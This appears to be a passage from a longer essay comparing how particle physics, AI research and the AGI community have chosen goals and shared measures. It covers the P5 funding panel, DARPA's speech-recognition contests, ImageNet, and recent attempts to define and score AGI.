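The consensus influenced theorists most. They developed supersymmetry, extra dimensions and several kinds of composite Higgs largely because they hoped these theories would make the Higgs mass natural. They shared a motive more than an approach, although supersymmetry was the favorite. The consensus also shaped, and still shapes, how experimenters analyze their data. The Particle Data Group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) counts 40 new papers on supersymmetry, compared with 92 on the Higgs boson.

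Hossenfelder worries most about the effect on experiments. Expectations based on naturalness helped justify dozens of searches for dark matter and other new phenomena, which she estimates cost billions of dollars. She quotes two space scientists who advised funding agencies to "reach a consensus on which scientific frontiers are most likely to yield major breakthroughs". She fears that experiments chosen this way will test unpromising theories, find nothing, and leave theorists with little guidance for the next attempt.

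The LHC is a poor example of such waste. Without a Higgs boson or a substitute, Standard Model calculations give probabilities above 100% for some collisions at around 1 TeV. Physicists therefore knew that a collider reaching those energies would find one or the other. Anything else it might find was speculation, according to *Perspectives and Questions* (2025). The detectors could also record many kinds of event unrelated to supersymmetry, and they have since revealed quantum entanglement in pairs of top quarks.

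Much of the equipment was therefore a good investment even though the favorite theory failed. Theorists' work was harder to reuse. Someone who has spent twenty years on supersymmetric models has useful mathematical skills, but many of those models describe particles that don't exist. This is an argument for spending shared money on tools that can help answer several questions, and for being more cautious about putting most of a field's theorists to work on one answer.

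### How the US panel ranks projects

Particle physicists also have to agree on which machines to build, because no university can afford one alone. In the United States, they do this through the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5, which advises the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its two most recent reports date from 2014 and 2023. *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2024), the published version of the 2023 report, describes how the panel worked.

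Physicists first held a long community study called Snowmass, in which anyone could propose ideas. The agencies then appointed about thirty panelists and gave them two budgets to plan for. The baseline budget would follow the levels in a 2022 law until 2027 and then grow by 3% a year. The tighter budget would grow by 2% a year from 2024. Because the panel expected 3% inflation, the tighter budget would lose about 9% of its buying power in ten years.

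The panelists held town halls, visited laboratories and grouped the field's questions into three themes and six "science drivers", such as the nature of dark matter and the mysteries of neutrinos. They judged medium and large projects on scientific merit first and then on how ready the designs were. A separate group of experts checked the costs, schedules and risks of the large projects. The Snowmass proposals would have cost many times the available money, so the panelists spent most of their effort deciding what to leave out.

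Finishing projects already under way came before anything new. The panel then ranked five major new projects:

1. CMB-S4, a set of telescopes to study the oldest light in the universe;
2. an expansion of DUNE, an experiment that will send neutrinos from Illinois to a detector deep underground in South Dakota;
3. a share in a collider in Europe or Japan that would mass-produce Higgs bosons;
4. a very sensitive detector for WIMP dark matter;
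5. IceCube-Gen2, a larger neutrino observatory at the South Pole.

The 2014 panel had used a similar scheme with five drivers. The 2023 panel kept most of them and split a broad one, "explore the unknown", into direct searches for new particles and searches for their indirect effects. Supersymmetry was not a driver in either report. Both panels listed questions and left the answers open, so physicists who disagreed about naturalness could still support the same list.

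The null results did affect the 2023 plan. The panel wrote that the search for dark matter had so far concentrated on WIMPs, and that theories of other candidates had matured since 2014. Small experiments can search for some of these candidates. The panel also concluded that a thorough study of the energies relevant to the Higgs would need a collider about ten times as powerful as the LHC, more than physicists had previously assumed. The higher estimate could be a sensible response to new evidence, or it could be another postponement of the test that naturalness failed at the LHC. The panel recommended research on how to build such a collider without committing to building one.

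### What happened to the ranked projects

Most of the major projects in the 2014 plan went ahead. By 2023, an upgrade of the LHC and the first phase of DUNE were under construction, and the plan's medium-sized dark matter experiments were either producing results or nearly finished. In its May 2024 response to the new report, DOE said it would make finishing existing projects its highest priority.

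CMB-S4 had stronger backing than almost any other proposal. The 2014 panel recommended it, a survey of American astronomers endorsed it in 2021, and the 2023 panel ranked it first among the new projects. In 2024 another advisory panel judged its potential contribution to world-leading science "absolutely central", according to a presentation by CMB-S4 (2024). Berkeley Lab, which led DOE's part of the work, said the collaboration had 450 scientists from more than 100 institutions. NSF had awarded up to $21.4 million to design the telescopes.

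The 2023 panel had called it critical to observe from both Chile and the South Pole, and it kept the whole project even under the tighter budget. In 2024 the South Pole became unavailable for about a decade, and the team redesigned the experiment for Chile alone (CMB-S4, 2025). On July 9, 2025, DOE and NSF announced that they could "no longer support" the project. They gave no reason in their statement, which CMB-S4 published in full, but said that research on the oldest light remained a priority and that they would look at limited upgrades to existing telescopes.

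### Does a united field win money?

The 2023 panel credited the 2014 plan with making the United States a leader in several areas. The claim is plausible, since an agency can more easily defend a project to Congress when rival physicists aren't attacking it. But the panelists mostly came from the field they were praising, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan. Large, half-built projects also tend to survive because stopping them is embarrassing and expensive.

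CMB-S4 shows that agreement isn't enough. Its supporters spent more than ten years doing nearly everything that advocates of a united front recommend, and the project still ended before construction. P5 had planned for a shortage of money and warned that the South Pole station needed maintenance, but it had no alternative ready if the South Pole became unavailable. P5 also works within budgets that the agencies supply, so it has more control over how physicists divide the money than over how much they get.

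The complaint that small and unusual projects lose out has some support in the report. The panel generally did not assess individual projects costing under $50 million. Among the larger proposals, it turned down MATHUSLA, a detector that would sit away from the LHC's collision point to catch long-lived particles that the main detectors could miss, although it thought MATHUSLA had large discovery potential. It also rejected an experiment to measure a subtle electrical property of the proton, saying that the scientific case needed to mature. Both decisions may have been right, but favoring mature projects puts those that still need money to develop their case at a disadvantage.

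Cheap experiments can still make important discoveries. COHERENT, a small experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recently detected a neutrino interaction that nobody had observed before. To encourage more work on this scale, the panel recommended a new competitive program for small experiments, with regular calls for proposals, and suggested that a smaller MATHUSLA might qualify. It also asked for more money for theory and instrument research, which it considered underfunded. Under the tighter budget, though, the new program would shrink, while CMB-S4, the top-ranked large project, would keep its full scope.

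### What AGI research lacks

P5 depends on conditions that AGI research mostly lacks. Particle physicists need the same few accelerators and telescopes, so a team whose project isn't chosen usually can't go ahead alone, but it can often join one that was. The largest AI computing clusters belong to competing companies. AGI researchers can often test an unpopular idea on a small scale without anyone's permission, which makes a common ranking less necessary, but they can't count on access to the largest clusters.

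Particle physics in the United States also gets most of its money from DOE, with NSF as a smaller partner, so a ranking goes to the people who can act on it. A similar panel for AGI would address companies with their own plans, which could ignore it as easily as British universities ignored the Royal Society's letter. It might have more influence over public grants, but these are a small part of total AGI research funding.

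The Standard Model may be the hardest condition for AGI research to reproduce. Physicists use it to predict how many collisions of each kind they should see if there are no new particles, so they can learn from an experiment even when it finds none. Without a comparable theory, an AGI panel could still rank projects by cost and likely usefulness, but it would have trouble telling from the results whether it had chosen the right problems.

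## Artificial intelligence from 1956 to 2021: no shared measure, then a single one

For about the first thirty years of the field, AI researchers had no common test for their programs. In the late 1980s an American military agency introduced one, which scored programs on a fixed task. By 2021 most of the field was working on a single approach. Koch and Peterson (2024) reconstruct this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using archives, 45 interviews, and about 90,000 papers published in 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. They conclude that the common test made rapid progress possible and also helped to narrow the field.

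### Rival schools after Dartmouth

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Its organizers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This gave the new field a loose goal, but the participants disagreed about what intelligence was.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving. John McCarthy favored formal logic. Marvin Minsky thought intelligence would emerge from many simple modules, each with a narrow function. All four worked on symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates words and concepts according to explicit rules. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, preferred neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple artificial neurons.

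McCarthy and Minsky began as close colleagues at MIT, but McCarthy left to found a rival school at Stanford. He later regretted that AI researchers had formed "separate empires" and didn't talk to one another enough. Minsky said of McCarthy's program: "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't."

Experiments could not settle such disputes, because the schools didn't agree on what a good theory should do. Some wanted programs to resemble the brain, some wanted them to resemble the mind, and others cared most about mathematical rigor or simplicity. Researchers mostly demonstrated their methods on toy problems, such as small puzzles and imaginary worlds of colored blocks. Methods that worked on these problems seldom worked on larger ones. A program with three choices at each step can reach 59,049 positions in ten steps, but one with thirty choices can reach about 590 trillion.

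### Money for people

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for much of this work. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing program in the early 1960s, believed in funding "people, not projects". In 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million, worth more than $20 million in 2023, and much of it went to Minsky. According to Koch and Peterson, researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon then received two to three million dollars a year for decades, with few conditions.

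Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, remembered meetings where 20 or 30 grant holders talked about science for a few days and helped ARPA plan its next projects. By the 1980s many of the agency's managers could not judge the work themselves, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them, so managers watched the speakers for signs of confidence or nervousness.

Koch and Peterson think this freedom hurt AI, because nobody had to build a proper system for judging results. But the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in *Communications of the ACM*, that Licklider's office also helped create computer graphics and the network that became the internet, with equally informal funding. Funding trusted people this way evidently doesn't prevent progress. The difference may be that anyone can tell whether a network delivers a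 message, whereas AI researchers had no comparable check on whether a program was a step toward intelligence.

### What a perceptron cannot do

In the late 1950s Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a neural network that learned to recognize simple images from a 400-pixel camera. Its operators showed it examples, and it adjusted its connections to fit them. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about the limits of networks with only one layer of adjustable connections.

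The simplest example uses one artificial neuron with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The neuron fires if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that change during training. Suppose it should fire only when exactly one input is on. It must not fire when both are off, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. Because *t* is not negative, their sum is also greater than *t*, so the neuron fires when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights can prevent this.

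A second layer removes this difficulty. One neuron can fire when at least one input is on, another when both are on, and a third only when the first fires and the second doesn't. But in 1969 researchers had no good general method for training networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", although they also said it was important to find out whether they were right.

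### Did the book stop research on neural networks?

The usual story is that the book ended neural network research. Koch and Peterson repeat it, writing that neural networks were dead for decades afterward. Minsky made a similar claim in 1981, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". Papert (1988) mocked this story by retelling it as a fairy tale. In his essay *One AI or Many*, symbolic AI is a jealous sister who wants "Lord DARPA's research funds" for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival.

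The dates do not fit the usual story well. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) found that two of the three main American groups had left before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing for antennas and telephones. A team at the Stanford Research Institute had moved into symbolic AI and robotics after its money for neural networks ran out in 1966.

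Rosenblatt stayed, but he could not pay for the large machines he wanted. The Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had already chosen symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. When he died in a boating accident in 1971, Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak.

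His colleague David Block did reply to Minsky and Papert, objecting in a 1970 review that their single-layer machine was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron". By then few people were left to take up the argument. Olazaran concludes that researchers came to see the book as a refutation of neural networks because symbolic AI had already won. In a 1996 article, he adds that this reading helped make symbolic AI's position look legitimate.

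Olazaran's chronology is good evidence that the book did not start the decline. It doesn't rule out Minsky and Papert's arguments as a cause, because other researchers knew them by the mid-1960s. Olazaran also assumes on principle that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific dispute ends, so he was unlikely to give technical reasons much weight. Yet one of his own witnesses, Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, thought that a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

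The book probably did more to keep people away from neural networks afterward. Haigh looked at AI textbooks in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column in *Communications of the ACM*. Patrick Winston's, the most widely used of the 1970s, never mentioned neural networks, and Elaine Rich's, from 1983, dismissed them in two sentences. As with von Neumann's proof, people took a mathematical result to exclude more than it did. But the skeptics in AI had a better excuse, because the supporters of neural networks had no working counterexample like Bohm's.

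### The collapse of the 1980s

Symbolic AI's main commercial hope was the expert system, a program that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure its computers, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative. Then the market collapsed, and by the end of the 1980s grants were hard to get and researchers were avoiding the name "AI".

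Koch and Peterson blame the lack of evaluation, which had allowed researchers to live on promises. Haigh's account suggests a less philosophical cause. Customers found that a system meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain it. In 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few companies could afford that. XCON had been judged by a clear measure, the money it saved, so better measurement would not have rescued the industry by itself. *[sic]*

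The two accounts also differ about the 1970s. Koch and Peterson describe an earlier "AI winter" from 1971 to 1974 and say DARPA protected its favorites from it. Haigh doubts that there was a general slump. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. The field could evidently keep growing for years without a common test, even if it wasn't getting much closer to its goal.

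### DARPA's contests

Speech recognition had a particularly bad name. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for the subject, proposed a way to see what the agency was getting for its money. His colleague Charles Wayne organized the first contest in 1987. It worked like this:

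1. DARPA chose a narrow task, transcribing recorded speech.
2. Each team developed its program on sample recordings that came with correct transcripts.
3. The programs then transcribed new recordings that the teams had not seen.
4. Every program received one score, based on the share of words it got right.
5. The winner got the grant, but all the teams had to explain their methods.

The hidden recordings mattered most because a program could get a perfect score on the samples by memorizing them and still be useless on anything new. Uniform scoring mattered too, and Pallett (1989), who ran the tests for the government's standards institute, lists common scoring software among its achievements. One speech researcher complained that the whole exercise was "like being in first grade again".

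In 1987 Carnegie Mellon entered a program based on hand-written rules. The engineering company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method from the 1960s. Such a model searches for the sequence of words *W* that makes P(sounds | *W*) × P(*W*) as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of hearing those sounds if the speaker said *W*, and the second is the probability that anyone would say *W*. "Two" and "too" sound alike, so the first factor cannot separate them. But "two" follows "the" far more often than "too" does in ordinary text, so the model selects "two" after "the". It estimates all these probabilities from data, so nobody has to write grammar rules.

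The statistical model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively in 1988. Koch and Peterson say that five more teams took part in the second year, but Pallett names only four organizations in the early tests, so the number of competitors is uncertain. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not changed their minds. Counting wrong words was a crude test because it treated trivial and ruinous errors alike, but it gave both sides a result they could not easily explain away.

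Statistical methods were working at IBM before DARPA's contests. In a second 2024 column, *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had been using hidden Markov models since the 1970s. The group trained them on 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust suits. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. The contests let people outside IBM see the advantage of these methods and persuaded them to switch.

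Other specialties soon copied the format, which became known as benchmarking. Wayne (1991), in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, already described both programs as ones that "emphasize objective performance evaluation". Conferences and companies began to run their own contests. Eventually a paper had little chance at the leading machine learning conferences without a record score, although a record did not guarantee acceptance.

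For about 25 years, researchers agreed on this measure but not on an approach. They used decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks, and each was popular for a time. With the data and computers of the time, all of these methods were reasonably accurate. According to Haigh, the variety also arose because people had lost faith in symbolic AI and were willing to try almost anything. Reviewers still cared about other qualities too, such as how much data a method needed or how well people could understand its decisions.

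### ImageNet and AlexNet

Neural networks came back slowly. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. It works backward from the error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. Bell Labs used such networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial check readers used them too. But training was slow and unpredictable, and by the early 2000s most researchers preferred other methods. Much of the work on neural networks continued outside the old centers of AI, including in Toronto, Montreal and Lugano, Switzerland.

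ImageNet was a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in which people had labeled the objects. It was the largest labeled set an academic group had ever assembled, and its creators built it by hiring low-paid workers online. They also held an annual contest to identify the main object in new photographs. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a neural network. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

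AlexNet's design was close to that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The main difference was size, with about 10,000 adjustable parameters in LeCun's network and 60 million in AlexNet. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on graphics chips, which were designed for video games but are also good at the many simple calculations a network needs. Other methods could not benefit nearly as much from these chips or from so many photographs.

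The shared measure had allowed a neglected approach to win. The contest's judges could see that AlexNet had made far fewer mistakes without believing in neural networks or having a theory of why they worked. A committee choosing the most promising approach to computer vision in 2005 would probably not have picked neural networks.

Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topics of their 90,000 papers for five approaches and estimated how fast papers on each were appearing. The rate for neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing quickly, the other approaches' share of it shrank. Most of this change could have come from newcomers choosing neural networks, with few researchers abandoning other methods, so Koch and Peterson's statement that deep learning grew "at the expense" of other research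 may suggest more than they found. Papers at leading venues are also a poor guide to what practitioners use, and the older methods remain common where data are scarce.

### Why small changes pay

Suppose the best image classifier is right 90% of the time, and researchers' adjustments add one percentage point a year. A doctoral student has an idea for a different method that would start at 82% and gain three points a year. The new method would need four years to catch up. If reviewers insist on a record score, the student will publish nothing in that time, while someone who adds half a point to the leading method can publish within months.

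The rule that teams must share their methods widens this difference, because anyone can download the leading method and start from there, while the inventor of a new one has to build everything. The leading method also has the head start in engineering that Fishman and Hancox-Li described.

Companies had similar reasons to be cautious. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was "really unpredictable". Companies also spent more than the US government did. Koch and Peterson estimate that in 2022 the government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

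A single score can favor caution, but it also clearly rewards anyone who makes a large jump, as BBN and Hinton's group did. The people working on a method still need support during the years when it loses, and a contest that rewards only the winner will not provide it.

### Did the shared measure produce the progress?

Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because researchers gave up control of their agenda. If they are right, this is a problem for Polanyi's argument against central direction, because the field did better when DARPA picked the tasks than when its leading figures picked their own.

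DARPA imposed a problem and a measure but left the choice of method to the teams, so the case is less damaging to Polanyi's argument than it looks. The teams could see one another's results and copy what worked, much like the helpers in his jigsaw puzzle, and they later agreed on an approach based on the scores.

The contests also selected among methods that already existed. Hidden Markov models were about twenty years old in 1987, and so were the main ideas in AlexNet in 2012. A few people had kept working on neural networks through decades when they were unfashionable, which is the kind of open exploration that the shared measure is supposed to have replaced. Faster computers and more data would have helped statistical methods even without the contests. Nobody can say how much the contests, the earlier research, and the better computers and data each contributed, because there is no history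 of AI without DARPA's contests to compare against.

A test from outside AI suggests that a common measure is not enough. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran the same kind of contest on data about disadvantaged families. The data were too sparse for the competing programs to do well. Speech and images were better subjects because the recordings and photographs contained nearly everything a program needed to find the answer.

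The evidence that the measure narrowed the field is also mixed. From the late 1980s to 2012, researchers shared the measure and still used many approaches. The field narrowed after one approach began to improve reliably with more data and computing power, which a few companies had in abundance. In a revised version of their history, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, Koch and Peterson call the relationship between benchmarks and large neural networks a "symbiosis". The networks excelled at accuracy, which the benchmarks measured. Because people could not see how the networks reached their answers, they found the networks harder to judge in other ways and relied on benchmarks even more.

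Some researchers strongly objected to this. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted a prize at a leading machine learning conference with a speech that compared deep learning to alchemy. They complained that engineers got networks to work by trial and error and no longer asked for the mathematical guarantees that reviewers had once demanded. LeCun replied angrily that avoiding a working method because no theory explains it yet was like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

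LeCun was right about which methods to use, but Rahimi and Recht had identified a real drawback. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a long-running contest among structural biologists so convincingly that many considered the task solved. Koch and Peterson say it brought biologists no closer to understanding how a protein folds. Whether that matters depends on the goal, since someone designing a drug may need only the shape.

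### The case for benchmarks and for other standards

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt begins by agreeing with critics that benchmarks can perpetuate social biases, that they depend on badly paid labelers, and that they give large companies an advantage. He finds the scientific case for benchmarks much less clear, and wants to explain why they have nevertheless driven so much progress. He says the competition over ImageNet was inseparable from the rise of deep learning.

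When thousands of researchers tune their programs to the same test, the programs may eventually fit its peculiarities, as Burfoot suspected of automated planning. In 2019 Recht and three colleagues checked for this by collecting new test photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores were a poor guide to how well a program would do on even slightly different pictures. But the programs ranked in almost the same order. A benchmark can therefore be a bad measure of ability and still be a good way to tell which of two methods is better, which is all that DARPA's contests required.

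That defense works only if the task is worth doing well. According to a study discussed in an AIhub interview, about 12 of roughly 400 institutions had produced the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning papers, and researchers often used a dataset for a task other than the one its makers had intended. Researchers may learn little about the problem they care about from a reliable ranking on such a task.

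Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) go further in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, arguing that the tables of scores in computational linguistics papers are irrelevant to knowledge, bad for the environment and too closely tied to commerce. The first charge is too strong, since a table of scores did more than decades of debate to settle whether rules or statistics worked better for speech. It applies better to many later papers, in which a gain of a fraction of a point may teach readers nothing about language.

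A more modest reform would give credit for qualities besides accuracy. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it was trained on. The graph can show that a method is less accurate than another with a million examples but more accurate with a thousand, which a single score would hide. Reviewers could also give some credit for a new idea before it beats the leading method, because nobody can be sure what it will be good for. Graphics chips, for example, were designed for games and only later used to train neural networks.

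However, if reviewers accept accuracy, economy with data, clarity and originality as separate grounds for success, most teams will be able to claim that they are winning at something. AI's rival schools could do that before 1987, which was one reason their arguments never ended.

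## The AGI community's search for a common goal since 2008

When researchers began holding AGI conferences in 2008, they wanted to build general intelligence, but each group demonstrated its own system on its own tasks, much as speech researchers had before DARPA's contests. Some tried to draw a map of the field that every group could use. Others later tried to define AGI precisely enough to score a system. Critics have since argued that AI research should not have a single goal.

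### The roadmap workshop

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to plan a route to human-level AI. Adams, Arel and ten colleagues wrote up the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought the greatest obstacle, apart from the technical difficulties, was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results. There were nearly as many AGI designs as researchers. Nearly every project that gave its system a robotic or simulated body had done so in its own incompatible way, so other groups usually could not repeat the work.

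Researchers in the AGI community could not agree on a definition of general intelligence, but they did agree on a practical goal, which Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, had proposed in 2005. Nilsson said that AI would reach human level when machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He required a general system that could learn, or be taught, any of thousands of jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose programs. Without this requirement, ordinary automation could eventually pass his employment test.

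Nilsson's test gave the roadmap an end goal but no starting point, since the groups began from very different kinds of system. Adams and colleagues decided to follow human development from birth to adulthood. One axis of their map shows Jean Piaget's four stages of childhood, from an infant's grasping and crawling to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other is based on Lev Vygotsky's work on how children learn from the people and culture around them. They placed several test scenarios on this map.

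| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many unfamiliar games from the picture, sound and score |
| Preschool | Play and learn like a young child, as a robot or in a virtual world |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass its tests |
| Stories and scenes | Turn a story into a film sequence, or describe a film in words |
| School | Join a real high school class as a student on a screen |
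| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar house and make the householder a cup of coffee |

Adams and colleagues counted seven scenarios, and the seventh seems to be Nilsson's test, which is also on the map. The coffee test came from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that any robot would ever pass it. The robot may ask questions, but it has to find the kitchen and work out how to make coffee with whatever equipment is there. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in most homes after a week's practice.

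They also listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory and social interaction, but refused to say which should come first. Researchers who favored robotics or deep learning wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who favored logic wanted to start with language and inference, so any official order would have favored one group's approach.

This refusal looks wise now, because LLMs did not develop abilities in the order that children do. Children remember people and places long before they can do calculus, but when *A Definition of AGI* tested GPT-5 in 2025, the model got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. If the workshop had made a child's memory a precondition for schoolwork, it would have directed researchers away from the systems that made the most progress.

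But the refusal also made the roadmap less useful for settling arguments. Adams and colleagues did not want to organize a contest because it would have had to prioritize some tasks and would have appealed only to certain schools of thought. DARPA's contests had worked because every team had to attempt the same narrow task. A group that can choose which scenario and abilities to work on is unlikely to get a result that forces it to admit its approach is worse.

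Scoring was also difficult. They suggested that a system which did well in half the areas of competence, across several scenarios, would have made very substantial progress, and that one at 90% would be close to the goal, but they admitted that this measure was imprecise. They also worried that somebody could pass a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs and a simple rule for choosing between them. To prevent this, they proposed defining the tasks broadly and setting them in places the developers had not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool.

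Some of the ideas reappeared later, but it is unclear whether any laboratory adopted the scenarios as a set. The psychologist Gary Marcus later proposed five tests for AGI, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. That resembles the coffee test, which is usually traced to Wozniak rather than to the roadmap. Learning unfamiliar video games has become a standard test, most recently in ARC-AGI-3, though researchers could easily have thought of that without the workshop. The preschool idea goes back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing suggested that programmers simulate a child's mind instead of an adult's.

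The workshop did not unite the community. In the February 2026 version of his introduction, Wang writes that the community "has yet to converge on a common objective or technology" and that its roadmaps only partly overlap. Even the word "general" has several meanings. Many people take it to mean that a system can solve every problem humans can solve, which makes LLMs look like the right path. Researchers who work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can fully run, take it to mean that a system can solve every computable problem. In Wang's own project, NARS, a general system can try to solve any problem it can represent, though it may fail at most of those it tries.

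### A warning from AI and cognitive science

One reason to be wary of convergence is that a field may settle on an easier question than the one it started with. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argued in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* (about 2014) that this had already happened twice. In their account, AI and cognitive science both began with an interest in minds of every kind, but AI retreated to problems that suited the methods of computer science and cognitive science to the human mind. The Cognitive Science Society's website described understanding the human mind as the field's common goal.

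Most AI researchers saw the same change as progress. Russell and Norvig's textbook described it as AI adopting the scientific method, because researchers now built on existing theories and backed their claims with theorems or experiments. That is close to what Kuhn called normal science. Wang and colleagues did not deny the work's value but thought it no longer addressed the original question.

Their main complaint was that algorithms are fixed procedures, so a conventional program always handles the same problem with the same steps, or at least the same probabilities of each step. A person may handle the same problem differently on Tuesday because of something that happened on Monday. They proposed that an intelligent system should likewise choose each small step according to its history and situation. Abilities that AI researchers study separately, such as learning from one example and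 learning throughout life, would then emerge together. They thought treating these abilities as separate problems made AGI harder to build.

Part of this argument now looks weaker. LLMs came out of the mainstream tradition that Wang and colleagues criticized for its fixed learning procedures and narrow targets, yet they are far more general than anything else AI researchers have built. They are trained to predict the next word, which had looked like the sort of limited, manageable goal that would not lead to general intelligence. However, Wang and colleagues also predicted that conventional learning algorithms could never produce the continuous learning seen in people, and GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories fits that prediction.

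### Levels of AGI

Companies then began to claim that they were close to AGI, and the vague goal became more of a problem. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and six colleagues at Google DeepMind examined nine existing definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain. They also argued that the definition should not require a body or deployment, because a law or a cautious company could delay deployment for years.

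"Levels of AGI" proposes a scale for performance and a separate distinction between narrow and general systems, rather than a single threshold for AGI. Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
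| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level but was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues classified it as an Emerging AGI.

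The rating depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on four tasks out of ten, the 60th on three and the 30th on the other three. It is Competent or better on seven. If "most" means more than half, it is a Competent AGI, but if it means nine in ten, it is only Emerging. Morris and colleagues thought the threshold should be very high but declined to give a number. They also left open which tasks should count and did not propose a benchmark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think generality should have five levels of its own instead of two.

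The scale has been useful for translating between definitions. Morris and colleagues matched the OpenAI charter's definition to Exceptional AGI and several others to Competent AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI. People can agree to use such a scale without agreeing on which level to aim for, so it helps more with describing progress than with choosing a goal.

### From levels to a score

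*A Definition of AGI* supplied the tasks that the levels lacked. Its 33 authors took them from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking for patterns in more than a century of ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and divides those into narrower ones. The authors chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

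| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

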